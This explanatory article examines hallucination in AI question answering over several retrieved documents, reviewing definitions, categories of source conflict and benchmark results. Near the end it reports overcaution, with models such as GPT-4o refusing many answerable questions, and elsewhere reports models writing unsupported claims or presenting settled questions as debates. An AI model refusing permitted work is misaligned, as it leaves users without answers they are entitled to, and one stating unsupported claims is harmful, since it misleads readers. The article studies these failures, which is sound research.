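# Hallucination in Question Answering over Several Documents That Repeat, Complement or Contradict One Another

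## What is generative question answering, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

Generative question answering means answering a question in newly written text. The older approach, extractive question answering, copies a few words out of a document. That works for "Who wrote *Emma*?" but works badly for most "why" and "how" questions, because no single passage contains the answer. Many current systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component, the retriever, finds documents and a large language model (LLM), the generator, writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews and chatbots that search the web work this way.

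In generative question answering, a hallucination is a statement in the answer that the documents contradict or do not support. This definition is clear enough for one document but less clear for several.

### One question, from search to answer

Suppose someone asks, "When and why did the Kestrel Bay ferry stop running?" The ferry is an invention, and so are these three passages about it:

- A, from a local newspaper: "The Kestrel Bay ferry, which carried 40 cars, made its last crossing in March 2011."
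- B, from a travel site: "Ferry service across Kestrel Bay ended in March 2011."
- C, from the harbour board's report: "The ferry ran until October 2012, when the board withdrew it because the new bridge had taken most of its passengers."

Before anyone asks a question, the system's builders split their documents into short passages, or chunks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends splitting at sentence or section boundaries, with small overlaps between chunks. A neural network then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar content get similar vectors. Lewis, Perez and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), the paper that introduced RAG.

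When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and searches for the chunks with the closest vectors. Lewis and colleagues scored closeness with the dot product of the two vectors. This score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or agrees with the one ranked above it. Some systems run several searches at once, which Google calls "query fan-out" in a guide for website owners (dated May 15, 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land). For example, a question about a weedy lawn might also trigger searches for herbicides and for ways to prevent weeds.

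Many systems then re-rank the candidates with a second, slower model and keep only the top few (Lewis and colleagues trained with five or ten). The system may also remove duplicates, check that the passages cover different aspects of the question, and favour recent or specialist sources. The remaining passages are the retrieved set. A filter for exact duplicates would keep both A and B, since their wording differs. A preference for recent pages can remove one side of a dispute before the generator receives either.

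The system then joins the passages and the question into one prompt, typically by placing them end to end, according to *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026). From that prompt the generator writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If q is the question, d₁ to dₖ the passages and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

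p(y | q, d₁, …, dₖ) = ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | q, d₁, …, dₖ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Each token the model generates depends on the question, all the passages and the answer so far. No separate step compares the passages with one another or checks a finished sentence against them, unless a developer adds one.

The original design handled the passages differently, and its arithmetic is easier to inspect. In the version that Lewis and colleagues called RAG-Token, the generator reads each passage z separately, and the system averages the predictions, weighting each passage by its retrieval score:

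p(yᵢ) = Σ_z p(z | q) · p(yᵢ | q, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose passages A and B each have a weight of 0.3 and make "2011" nearly certain as the next token, while passage C has a weight of 0.4 and makes "2012" nearly certain. Then "2011" has a probability of about 0.6 and "2012" about 0.4. The system will probably write "2011", and the reader won't see that the passages disagreed. Passages joined in a single prompt have no explicit weights like these. The network's internal computation determines how much each passage influences the answer, so researchers have to measure that influence by experiment.

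In newer systems, the generator also starts the searches. The *Web search tool* page in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs describes a loop in which Claude searches, receives results and may search again before it writes an answer with citations. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison can take ten or more. Recent versions can also write code that filters the results before they enter the prompt. The model answers questions about established facts without searching.

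### Faithful is not the same as correct

A model that answers without searching has to rely on parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When Lewis and colleagues gave their generator, a 2019 model called BART with 400 million parameters, the opening words "The Sun" and no documents, it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*. On one benchmark, their full system also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Parametric knowledge probably explains much of that, though not necessarily all of it, since a passage can hold clues to an answer without stating it.

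Such answers are correct, meaning true in the world. They may not be faithful, meaning supported by the retrieved set. The two properties come apart in both directions. Take passage A alone, and suppose the newspaper has the date right but the capacity wrong, because the ferry really carried 30 cars. Four answers are then possible:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "The last crossing was in March 2011." | "The ferry carried 40 cars." |
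| Unfaithful | "The ferry carried 30 cars." | "The last crossing was in June 2009." |

The answer "30 cars" is a hallucination by the definition above, but it is also the answer a reader would want. Researchers have long disagreed about whether to tolerate such cases. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) argued that, in principle, a summary may add background knowledge as long as the addition is true. In the paper's own data, however, most additions were not. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, with four summaries by models of the time and one by a journalist for each article. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Those models are now obsolete, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still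 use the distinction between faithful and factual.

### The claim in the 2022 survey

In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) give a short, influential argument linking hallucination to the use of several documents. Usually no single document contains the answer, so the generator has to work from several, which may hold "redundant, complementary, or contradictory information". They conclude that hallucination is therefore common in the answers.

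The weak point is the inference introduced by "thus", because the survey neither cites a source for it nor reports an experiment that tests it. Such an experiment would keep the question fixed, change only how the documents relate to one another, and count the hallucinations. In discussing remedies, the survey names two causes of hallucination in this task, which are irrelevant documents returned by the retriever and errors made by the generator. It does not list disagreement among documents as a separate cause.

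*Read before Generate! Faithful Long Form Question Answering with Machine Reading* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same phrase, as Dan Su and Pascale Fung worked on both papers. It uses the phrase to motivate a new system, which scores every retrieved sentence as evidence and steers the generator towards the sentences with high scores. On 50 questions, annotators preferred the system's answers for factual correctness 62% of the time and a strong rival's 4% of the time, with ties for the rest. This is decent evidence for the system, but it doesn't test the inference behind the phrase, because the researchers never sorted the questions by whether the passages repeated, complemented or contradicted one another. They did vary the number of passages, and answers matched the reference texts best with ten and worst with fifty. But overlap with a reference text is not a count of hallucinations,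 and the fiftieth passage is presumably less relevant than the tenth. The inference may well be right, but in 2022 it was still a hypothesis. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) repeats the description of the sources, with "conflicting" in place of "contradictory".

Ji and colleagues also distinguish between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Maynez and colleagues had already used these terms for summaries, with a slightly different meaning. They counted any misuse of the article's own material as intrinsic, even if the article did not flatly contradict the result.

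Their intrinsic example for question answering starts from the query "dow jones industrial average please?" The generated answer describes the Dow as an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes". According to Wikipedia, it tracks 30 prominent companies, so the source contradicts the answer. The extrinsic example is a request for the definition of "Sadducee", a member of an ancient Jewish sect. The answer defines a Sadducee as a deceitful person and gives a scheming politician as an example. Nothing in the source documents confirms this.

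The second error in the Dow Jones answer is that it gives May 26, 1896 as the date the index was last updated. Su and colleagues print extracts from the passages retrieved for this answer, and one of them gives that date as the day the index was first calculated. The generator could have copied this fact correctly from a single passage, so the error did not require two documents to disagree.

In their survey, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for generative question answering as a whole, and no automatic metric for it. Researchers mostly scored answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which tracks human judgment poorly, and then asked people to rate a small sample. Even the human ratings mixed up faithfulness and correctness, the two properties in the table above. Su and colleagues' annotators measured correctness, because they checked facts against Wikipedia,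 other web pages and the reference answer, but Ji and colleagues treat ratings of this kind as a measure of faithfulness. Such ratings penalize a generator for faithfully copying a newspaper's mistake, but not for ignoring the passages if its answer happens to be right.

Much of that gap has since closed. *RAGTruth* (2024) provided a corpus annotated for hallucinations that includes answers written from several passages, and newer metrics check an answer claim by claim. The two types of hallucination have remained in use more than the old metrics have. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, still separates contradiction with the input from "baseless information".

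### Three relations, three tasks

The survey's three adjectives do describe different jobs for the generator, and the ferry passages show all of them.

Passages A and B are redundant on the date, so the generator only has to state it once. Treating them as independent evidence would be a mistake, because the travel site may have copied the newspaper.

A and C complement each other on the rest of the question. A gives no reason for the closure and C does, so a full answer has to combine them, but combining them can produce a sentence that no passage supports. An example is "The ferry stopped in March 2011 because the new bridge had taken most of its passengers." Each half has support in a passage, but the whole sentence has none, since C gives the bridge as the reason for a withdrawal in October 2012. If the bridge opened in early 2012, the sentence cannot be true. Checking the answer's atomic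 claims, the smallest statements that can be verified separately, would catch this error only if the "because" counts as a claim.

A and C also conflict over the date. The generator can give one date, report both, or give neither. Some apparent conflicts are not real, for instance when two passages describe different events, but A and C cannot both be right about the date. The same pair of passages is therefore complementary on one point and conflicting on another. Redundant, complementary and conflicting are labels for claims more than for whole documents, and a system that gives each document only one of these labels will miss such mixed cases.

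### When the source contradicts itself

The plain answer "The ferry stopped in March 2011" is not an extrinsic hallucination, because A and B support it. Since C contradicts it, whether it is an intrinsic hallucination depends on how the definition treats conflicting passages. If one contradicting passage makes an answer a hallucination, then "October 2012" and every other date are hallucinations too, and no generator could say when the ferry stopped without hallucinating. If one supporting passage is enough to clear a claim, both dates pass, and so does an answer that presents either one as settled fact without mentioning that the passages disagree.

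Treating the retrieved set as one long document does not help, because in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement. A document containing both A and C would therefore "support" the claim that the ferry sank in a storm.

The problem affects only disputed claims. "June 2009" is still intrinsic, because all three passages contradict it, and the storm is still extrinsic on any sensible reading. An answer that reports two sources for March 2011 and one for October 2012 is faithful under either rule, because it accurately describes the sources. The disagreement also doesn't change which date is correct, since the ferry stopped on a particular day regardless of what anyone wrote. But we can no longer ask whether "the source" supports the date, because that question makes sense only when the sources agree on one.

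*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) requires three things to be specified before a claim can be labelled. These are a reference world W (what counts as true for the task), a view V (the part of W that the model receives) and a conflict policy P (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). Together they define a function that marks each claim as true, false or unknown, and an answer hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false. In the paper's worked example for RAG, retrieved documents override parametric knowledge and are assumed to be factually correct. This policy resolves conflicts between the documents and the model's training, but not the conflict between A and C, because they cannot both be correct.

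So the evaluator needs a further rule. For the same sentence and the same retrieved documents, March 2011 is true if the majority wins, false if the operator's own records win, and unknown if disputed claims stay open. Liu and colleagues concede that such policies may be subjective when sources disagree, and they ask evaluators to state the policy they used. Oddly, an answer that flatly asserts a disputed date would not count as a hallucination under the third rule, because their framework applies the label only to false claims.

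## How do sources disagree, and what should an answer do about it?

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right response to disagreeing sources depends on why they disagree. They sort the reasons into five categories, each with its own expected response. Trusting the newest page makes sense for one of their example questions, "How many exoplanets have been discovered?", but doesn't help with another, "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?"

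### Five categories, five responses

| Category | Question | What the pages contain | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "Wednesday 10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | One direct answer, with no hedging |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; US commuters get to work faster by car | Combine the partial answers without presenting them as a debate |
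| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | One page calls it effective for type 2 diabetes; another advises people with diabetes against it | Say that the sources disagree and summarize each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure; mentioning older ones is optional |
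| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | April 4, 2017 and May 30, 2017 | Ignore the wrong page and answer from reliable ones |

Pages that don't answer the question don't count as disagreeing. For example, one of the Titanic pages gives 11 April 1912, but as the day the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland. "Misinformation" is broader here than in everyday use because it includes honest mistakes. Another *Prison Break* page gives May 30, 2017 as the date of the season's last episode, so whoever wrote the page with the wrong date probably mixed up the two dates.

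A response must present the facts in the expected way as well as get them right. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one response gave 258 as of May 2022 and added that other sources put the number above 260. Both figures came from source pages, but the response failed because it treated an outdated count as one side of a disagreement. A response that passed gave 279 as of March 2024 and then listed the older counts with their dates.

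### Could one person accept all the answers?

Complementary and conflicting information are often hard to tell apart. Cattan and colleagues had annotators ask whether the same person could plausibly agree with all the answers. For example, anyone can accept that "CI" in police work can mean either a confidential informant or a circle inspector. The two pages about commuting seem to contradict each other, but one person can accept both because some cities have fast bus lanes and many do not. A good answer therefore says that it depends on the city, not that experts disagree.

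The fasting question is closer to the border between complementary and contradictory. One page reports that in a few small studies fasting led to weight loss and lower insulin needs. A second says the diet is "not recommended" for people with diabetes. A cautious doctor could believe both, since a treatment can work in small trials and still be too risky to recommend. But the doctor can't easily reconcile the second page with the third, which calls fasting an effective treatment option for type 2 diabetes. Without the third page, an annotator could defend either label. If the second page had warned only people with type 1 diabetes, the three would arguably be complementary.

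*Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) presents NatConfQA, a benchmark built from fact-checking datasets. A question can have several valid answers, and each pair of answers has its own conflict label, so the whole set doesn't have to share one label. A model has to find the answers and identify which ones conflict.

Whether an annotator sees a conflict also depends on how much of each page they read. For "When did Toyota first come?", the short snippets in Google's results give 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look incompatible. The full articles show that the dates belong to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the first car releases. Cattan and colleagues therefore used longer extracts from the pages.

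Even with the full text, the test only separates complementary information from conflict. Nobody can accept both March 2011 and October 2012 as the end of the Kestrel Bay ferry. If the newspaper got the date wrong, this is misinformation, and the answer should leave that date out. If historians of the bay still disagree about the date, this is a case of conflicting opinions, a category that includes a lack of historical consensus, and the answer should give both dates. A reader may not be able to tell which it is from the passages alone.

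*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides conflicts differently, into six types. Three have one right answer: misinformation, changes over time, and "inferential" conflicts, in which one line of reasoning contains a mistake. The other three call for a balanced summary: differences of perspective, several things with the same name, and differences in how specific the answers are, such as "April 1912" and "10 April 1912". Cattan and colleagues don't count such a pair as a conflict and call for a plain answer, whereas Yang and colleagues want the answer to include both levels of detail and state that they are compatible. The difference hardly matters for the Titanic, but it could matter for a diagnosis, where one source names a syndrome and another the specific infection behind it.

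### How models do on CONFLICTS

To test models, Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS from 458 questions in existing datasets, each paired with an average of 9.2 search results. From each page they kept the 512-token stretch that best matched the question. Two annotators with linguistic training independently chose a category for each question, then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the results. To save reading time, the annotators also saw the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro had drawn from each page and were told to ignore it if it looked wrong. They never chose "other", the option for questions that fitted no category.

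In the first of two tasks, the models received definitions and examples of the five categories and had to choose the right one. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time. Always choosing "no conflict", the most common category, would have scored 35%, so the models had some ability to recognize the categories but still made many mistakes.

The second task was to write an answer with citations, under four prompts. The plain prompt contained only the question and the search results. Under the two-step prompt, the model first named the category and then took it into account when writing an answer. The one-step prompt asked for both at once. The fourth prompt supplied the annotators' category. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the expected response.

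| Model | Names the category correctly | Plain prompt | Two steps | One step | Correct category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.9 | 59.4 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 53.1 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 68.3 | 90.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.2 | 67.2 | 74.9 | 70.0 | 88.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.5 | 62.0 | 75.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3 | 65.7 | 75.1 | 69.9 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking mode | not reported | 68.3 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 89.3 |

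Having the models name the category of disagreement first raised the score by 9 points on average. The one-step prompt raised it by about 7 points according to the paper's table, though the text says 5.5. Supplying the correct category added 24 points. Qwen performed best when given the correct category, even though it was the worst at recognizing categories itself. This suggests that the models had more trouble identifying the kind of disagreement than writing a suitable answer.

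Ordinary measures of quality would have missed most of this, because an answer can score well on them and still present one side of an unresolved dispute as the truth. For the 228 questions with a single correct answer, responses included that answer 86% to 94% of the time, whatever the prompt. Between 88% and 98.5% of factual sentences had support in the search results.

The paper breaks down results by category for Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode. On questions with conflicting opinions, the share of answers that matched the expected response rose from 36.2% under the plain prompt to 73.3% when the model named the category first. The share stayed at 83.3% on complementary questions, barely changed on questions with outdated or false pages (74.2% to 75.8%), and fell from 78.4% to 74.7% on questions with no conflict. The improvement on conflicting opinions, which make up a quarter of the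 benchmark, therefore accounts for all of the model's overall gain, while the other categories together slightly reduced it.

The researchers also read 40 of this model's failures. On disputed questions it gave only one view, or gave several but strongly favoured one. On complementary questions it often gave only one of the correct answers. It tended to hedge when the pages agreed or when some were merely old.

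These scores come from an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the models tested. It agreed with human verdicts on 89 of 100 examples, which makes it reliable enough to detect a 24-point effect but not to rank models two or three points apart.

A follow-up suggests that the measure is hard to apply even for people. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five categories for a new benchmark of 736 examples. Human reviewers agreed closely on an example's category, with a kappa of 0.92 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether a response matched the expected behavior, with a kappa of 0.67, and the panel of LLM judges agreed with them at 0.41. Supplying the correct category also helped less than in the earlier study. It raised adherence to the expected response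 by 1.3 points in models that Mishra and colleagues had already trained to reason about conflict, and it lowered most scores in versions of the same models without that training. The four models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The models in both studies are old by now, but somewhat newer ones have trouble too. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. GPT-5 had the best accuracy on changes over time (68.0%) and misinformation (61.5%), and Claude had the best on inferential conflicts (44.3%). Gemini's accuracy on misinformation was only 38.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much higher share of CONFLICTS answers that included the correct fact, roughly 90%, because the tasks differ. A CONFLICTS response gets credit for containing the right answer even if it also repeats the wrong one. The false evidence in the newer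 dataset also includes passages that GPT-5 wrote to match the style of the true ones, down to the citations, and these are presumably harder to dismiss than a careless web page.

### How often do search results conflict?

Published estimates of how often sources disagree range from about a quarter of questions to about two thirds. The lowest comes from QACC, a dataset that Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*. They took 1,510 factual questions that an earlier project had marked as unambiguous and fetched up to ten Google results for each. A crowdworker then read the snippets one at a time. A question counted as conflicting if any two snippets gave different answers. 25% of the questions had conflicting results, and 10% had at least three different answers.

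This rule is deliberately looser than logical contradiction because the researchers wanted to include any differing answer that might mislead a model. Since the workers saw only snippets, some of the conflicts may be of the Toyota kind. For example, the answers to "When did Kendrick Lamar's first album come out?" included both 2003 and 2011, and the pages may well differ on what counts as an album. Only one annotator labelled each question. When an author rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict was present had a kappa of about 0.62. The rate of conflict also ranged from 19% to 29% across the dataset's splits, so about a quarter is a reasonable but rough estimate.

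The rate of conflict is much higher in ConfRAG, a benchmark from the ACL conference in 2026, at 57.2% of 1,814 questions. In CONFLICTS it is 65%, but that includes 115 questions whose sources give complementary information. If those are not counted as conflicts, the rate falls to 182 of 458 questions, or about 40%.

Most of the variation within this kind of research probably comes from the choice of questions. CONFLICTS draws on four earlier projects, and more than a third of its questions (162) come from ConflictingQA, a collection of contested yes-or-no questions. Mishra and colleagues used the same four projects for 508 of their examples and report the categories separately for each project. The last column of the table below combines conflicting opinions, outdated information and misinformation.

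| Where the questions come from | Questions | No conflict | Complementary | Incompatible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QACC (unambiguous facts) | 145 | 48% | 32% | 21% |
| SituatedQA (answers depend on time or place) | 141 | 30% | 35% | 34% |
| FreshQA (many fast-changing facts) | 85 | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| ConflictingQA (contested questions) | 137 | 6% | 39% | 55% |

With the same categories and procedure, the share of incompatible answers goes from 21% to 55%. Applying these rates to the mix of questions in CONFLICTS predicts 44%, close to the 40% its annotators found. None of these figures measures the rate for questions people type into a search engine, which could be lower than all of them. Cattan and colleagues warn against reading theirs as that rate, and Mishra and colleagues, who selected examples partly for how clear the conflict was, make no claim about it.

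Only 5 of the 458 questions in CONFLICTS, about 1%, involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues think this is because search engines keep unreliable pages out of the top ten. That is plausible, but the choice of questions also matters. A question can fall into this category only if it has a verifiable answer, which excludes much of ConflictingQA. In the newer benchmark, 36 of the 508 web examples, or 7%, involved misinformation, and 15 of those came from FreshQA. Mishra and colleagues usually took three of their five pages from the lower half of the search results, where there may be more mistakes. They also had a panel of language models label the examples, with people screening them. False pages are therefore probably uncommon near the top of Google's results, but 1% is not a firm estimate.

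Several other datasets contain disagreement by design, so they can't show how common disagreement is. For WikiContradict, researchers had annotators write questions that bring out the contradictions in passages Wikipedia's editors had tagged as contradictory. AmbigDocs contains questions about names that several people or things share, so its documents differ without any of them being wrong. Most of its questions would be complementary in the five-category scheme. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) adds misinformation and irrelevant documents to AmbigDocs to make a harder test called RAMDocs.

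Models do worse on questions whose search results conflict. Liu and colleagues gave three models the QACC snippets and one worked example, and counted the answers that matched the reference word for word. GPT-4o mini fell from 54% on questions without conflict to 43% on those with it, Claude 3 Sonnet from 53% to 36%, and Phi-3 Medium from 52% to 43%. Conflict may not explain the whole drop, since pages may disagree more often about obscure facts, which are harder for a model anyway. A second experiment avoided that problem by keeping the questions the same. The researchers took 3,610 questions and replaced the answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, in none, a quarter or half of the search results. With one worked example, Phi-3's exact matches fell from 30% to 29% and then to 26%. So conflicting pages seem to lower accuracy, although each replacement also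 removed a correct passage, which could explain part of the drop.

### Who decides that a dispute is open?

All these scores assume that the expected response is the right one, which is partly a value judgement. Cattan and colleagues describe it as an approximation of how a person would typically answer. When they compared their LLM judge with people, they were checking whether responses matched the expected kind, not whether readers wanted that kind. Few readers would object to getting the latest count of exoplanets. The objection is much stronger where conflicting opinions are hard to tell from misinformation, because the answer should present both sides if the sources differ in opinion but leave one out if it is misinformation.

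Their instructions to the models illustrate misinformation with a debatable example, the question "What is the capital of Israel?", with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the incorrect one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem, but most countries do not recognize the city as the capital. Dropping Tel Aviv is defensible because it is a poor answer on almost any view, but answering only "Jerusalem" hides a well-known dispute from the reader. Another team could reasonably have classified the question under conflicting opinions.

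The definitions of misinformation and conflicting opinions overlap. Misinformation requires a question with a verifiable answer, while conflicting opinions come from a "subjective or contentious topic", and many questions are both. For example, whether vaccines cause autism is verifiable but publicly contentious. A model that treats it as a conflict of opinions would summarize both sides neutrally. Researchers on science communication call this false balance, presenting a settled question as a debate between two comparable sides. According to work reviewed in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026), false balance weakens the public's sense that scientists agree.

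Even a carefully attributed answer, such as "Some sources report a link and others do not", can be faithful to the retrieved documents and still give the reader a false picture of the evidence. In their introduction, Cattan and colleagues limit neutral treatment to "authoritative perspectives", which would help, but then someone has to decide who the authorities are. The category given neutral treatment also groups contradictory research findings with matters of taste. If a large trial and a small, badly run trial disagree about a painkiller, treating them as equals is a mistake, and an even-handed tone makes it harder to notice.

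Yang and colleagues' scoring formula has the same problem. For questions of perspective, they estimate how much each document contributed to the answer and give the best score when the contributions are equal. If three documents support one view and a fourth supports another, equal use of the documents gives the first view three quarters of the answer, and giving the two views equal space would score worse. Neither split accounts for which view has better evidence. Two human annotators who rated the balance of 108 answers agreed at a kappa of only 0.52, so people don't share a very precise idea of balance.

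In a working system, several parties share the decision, and none has to disclose it. The search engine determines which pages reach the model. The developer writes the instructions and chooses the training. The model then guesses which category each question falls into, and on CONFLICTS the best model was wrong a third of the time. Models may already treat some topics as open by default, but the evidence is thin. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), models told to answer yes or no almost always did so, and at most 11% of replies in any condition were balanced. The exceptions clustered on abortion and LGBT rights, where some models gave balanced replies instead. The paper suggests that developers may have built this in, though the models could also have picked it up from their training text.

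Pressure from the user doesn't seem to produce false balance by itself, at least in small models. Cheon asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about climate change, vaccines and evolution, and varied how much doubt the user expressed. In single exchanges about climate, none of them presented the science as one view among several. Llama 3.1 asserted the consensus about three times as often when the user was strongly sceptical. On vaccines the same model did worse, and its rebuttals of common myths became somewhat weaker as the user's scepticism grew. But these models had no retrieved pages, and a sceptical document, unlike a sceptical user, supplies arguments and something to cite.

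CONFLICTS does include such documents. There, the one-step prompt that helped with one-sided answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in thinking mode from 36.2% to 69.8% on questions with conflicting opinions, but lowered it from 78.4% to 71.0% on questions where the pages agreed. The expected response to the latter is a direct answer without rival views or doubts, so at least some of the extra failures probably came from the model describing a debate where there was none. If most of the questions people ask have settled answers, a prompt that makes a model look for disagreement could do more harm than these averages suggest.

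## Why do models write things that none of the documents says?

When a model describes a debate among sources that agree, it makes a claim that none of them supports. Models also make unsupported claims when answering questions that nobody disputes, and they do so in at least five ways. The table gives an example of each, using the invented Kestrel Bay ferry and some extra passages about it.

| What goes wrong | Example | Can it happen with one document? |
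|---|---|---|
| The documents lack the answer and the model supplies one | No passage gives a reason for the closure, and the answer blames fuel prices | Yes |
| The model merges facts about namesakes | One passage concerns a different Kestrel Bay, whose ferry sank, and the answer says the ferry "sank in March 2011" | Rarely |
| The model adds a link | One passage says a new captain started in 2010 and another that accidents rose that year, and the answer blames the captain | Yes, but several passages offer more facts to link |
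| A qualification goes missing | "The last winter crossing was in March 2011" becomes "The last crossing was in March 2011" | Yes |
| The model overlooks a passage | The passage about the bridge is tenth of twenty, and the answer says the sources give no reason | Yes, if the document is long |

### How common are unsupported statements?

For the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, six models from 2023 each answered 989 everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question. Annotators marked every stretch of text that the passages contradicted or did not support, and 29.1% of the 5,934 answers had at least one. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions. The rate was about 5% for GPT-4 and 52% for the smallest Llama 2 model. Some of the marked statements were probably true, because the annotators marked any detail that the passages did not mention.

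Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) report a much higher figure, up to 75%, in *From Single to Multi*. They gave five models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations and asked for a bulleted summary of one subtopic. GPT-4o mini then compared each bullet with a list of the relevant points in the documents. Depending on the model and the number of documents, 20% to 45% of an average news summary matched nothing on the list, as did 52% to 75% of an average conversation summary.

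"Hallucinated" covers much more than invention here. When the researchers classified the errors in news summaries by hand, fabrications were at most 9% of any model's errors, and distorted details were 9% to 37%. Most of the errors were bullets that were too general to be useful, repetitive or off the subtopic. A bullet can be off the subtopic and still be supported by the documents, so 75% is a poor estimate of how much models invent.

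The study is also relevant to the 2022 survey's claim that working from several documents makes hallucination common. Going from two documents to ten changed the error rate by at most 5 points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the documents did not contradict one another, so this result applies only to sources that repeat or complement one another.

Bullets near the end of a summary were wrong more often than earlier ones, except for some vague opening remarks in the first three. GPT-4o and Gemini tended to finish by summing up the main lesson. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding needs to be replicated with current ones.

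A newer experiment suggests the same, though it measured the length of answers rather than the position of errors. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026), one generator answered 50 questions at different lengths from the same passages. GPT-5.1 graded faithfulness, roughly the share of an answer's claims that the passages support. One-sentence answers averaged 0.823, while detailed answers, about six times as long, averaged 0.644. Extra claims lower this share only if they are less well supported than the rest, so the added detail probably caused the drop. Longer answers aren't always less faithful, however. In another comparison in the paper, a prompt that asked for a citation for each claim scored 0.774, compared with 0.613 for a prompt that asked for a one-sentence answer.

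### When the documents lack the answer

*Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives a real example from its data in which a model was asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics and answered "Yuval Katzenelson". The right answer is Wilhelm Röntgen, but a retrieved passage described Katzenelson, an Israeli teenager, as a "first prize winner" in 2012. A model can therefore fill a gap with a similar-looking fact from the passages as well as with parametric knowledge. The passages support such an answer no better than one that comes from parametric knowledge.

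Park and Lee retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question in four datasets. They called a question unanswerable if none of the five contained the reference answer word for word, which was true of 24% to 35% of questions. Their prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On Natural Questions, one of the datasets, GPT-4o mini did so for 44% of the unanswerable questions, gave the reference answer anyway for 2%, and wrote something else for 54%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote something else for 96%. Gemma, another small model, recognized 52% of the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected 29% of the questions that the passages did answer.

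The scoring probably overstates the problem a little, because "something else" includes correct answers that are worded differently and cases where the reference answer is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which city is the largest in Ohio, and the reference answer is Cleveland. The correct answer is Columbus, which the scoring would presumably have marked as a hallucination.

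Belem and colleagues found similar behavior in summaries. They asked models to summarize subtopics that the documents never discussed, and to write "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo still wrote a summary in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models made this mistake more often as the number of documents grew, perhaps because a larger set contains more material that seems related to the topic.

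Somewhat newer models also have trouble declining to answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 models on questions and passages altered to introduce a flaw, such as a missing fact or a contradiction. The models had to decline and name the flaw. The best result was 73.0% with a single document (Claude 4 Sonnet) and 47.4% with several (DeepSeek-R1). A refusal that named the wrong flaw counted as a failure, so the failures were not necessarily all unsupported answers. The two tests also used different questions, so the number of documents may not explain the whole gap.

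Models can also be too cautious. In the single-document test, GPT-4o rejected over 60% of the questions it could have answered. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that when every retrieved document is irrelevant, models tend to refuse questions they could have answered correctly. Those refusals are right under a strict standard of faithfulness, but the user doesn't get the correct answer.

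*HopRefusalBench* (2026) finds that the difficulty for agents that answer by searching in several steps is deciding to decline. When they declined, they usually gave the right reason, whereas the models in *RefusalBench* often cited missing information whatever the flaw was.

### Two people with one name

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) asked models when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. The passages covered both Felix Grundy, who served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy, who served from December 1929 to December 1930. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote about a single Senator Grundy who served in 1929–30 "and again" from 1829 to 1838. GPT-4 gave each man his own dates.

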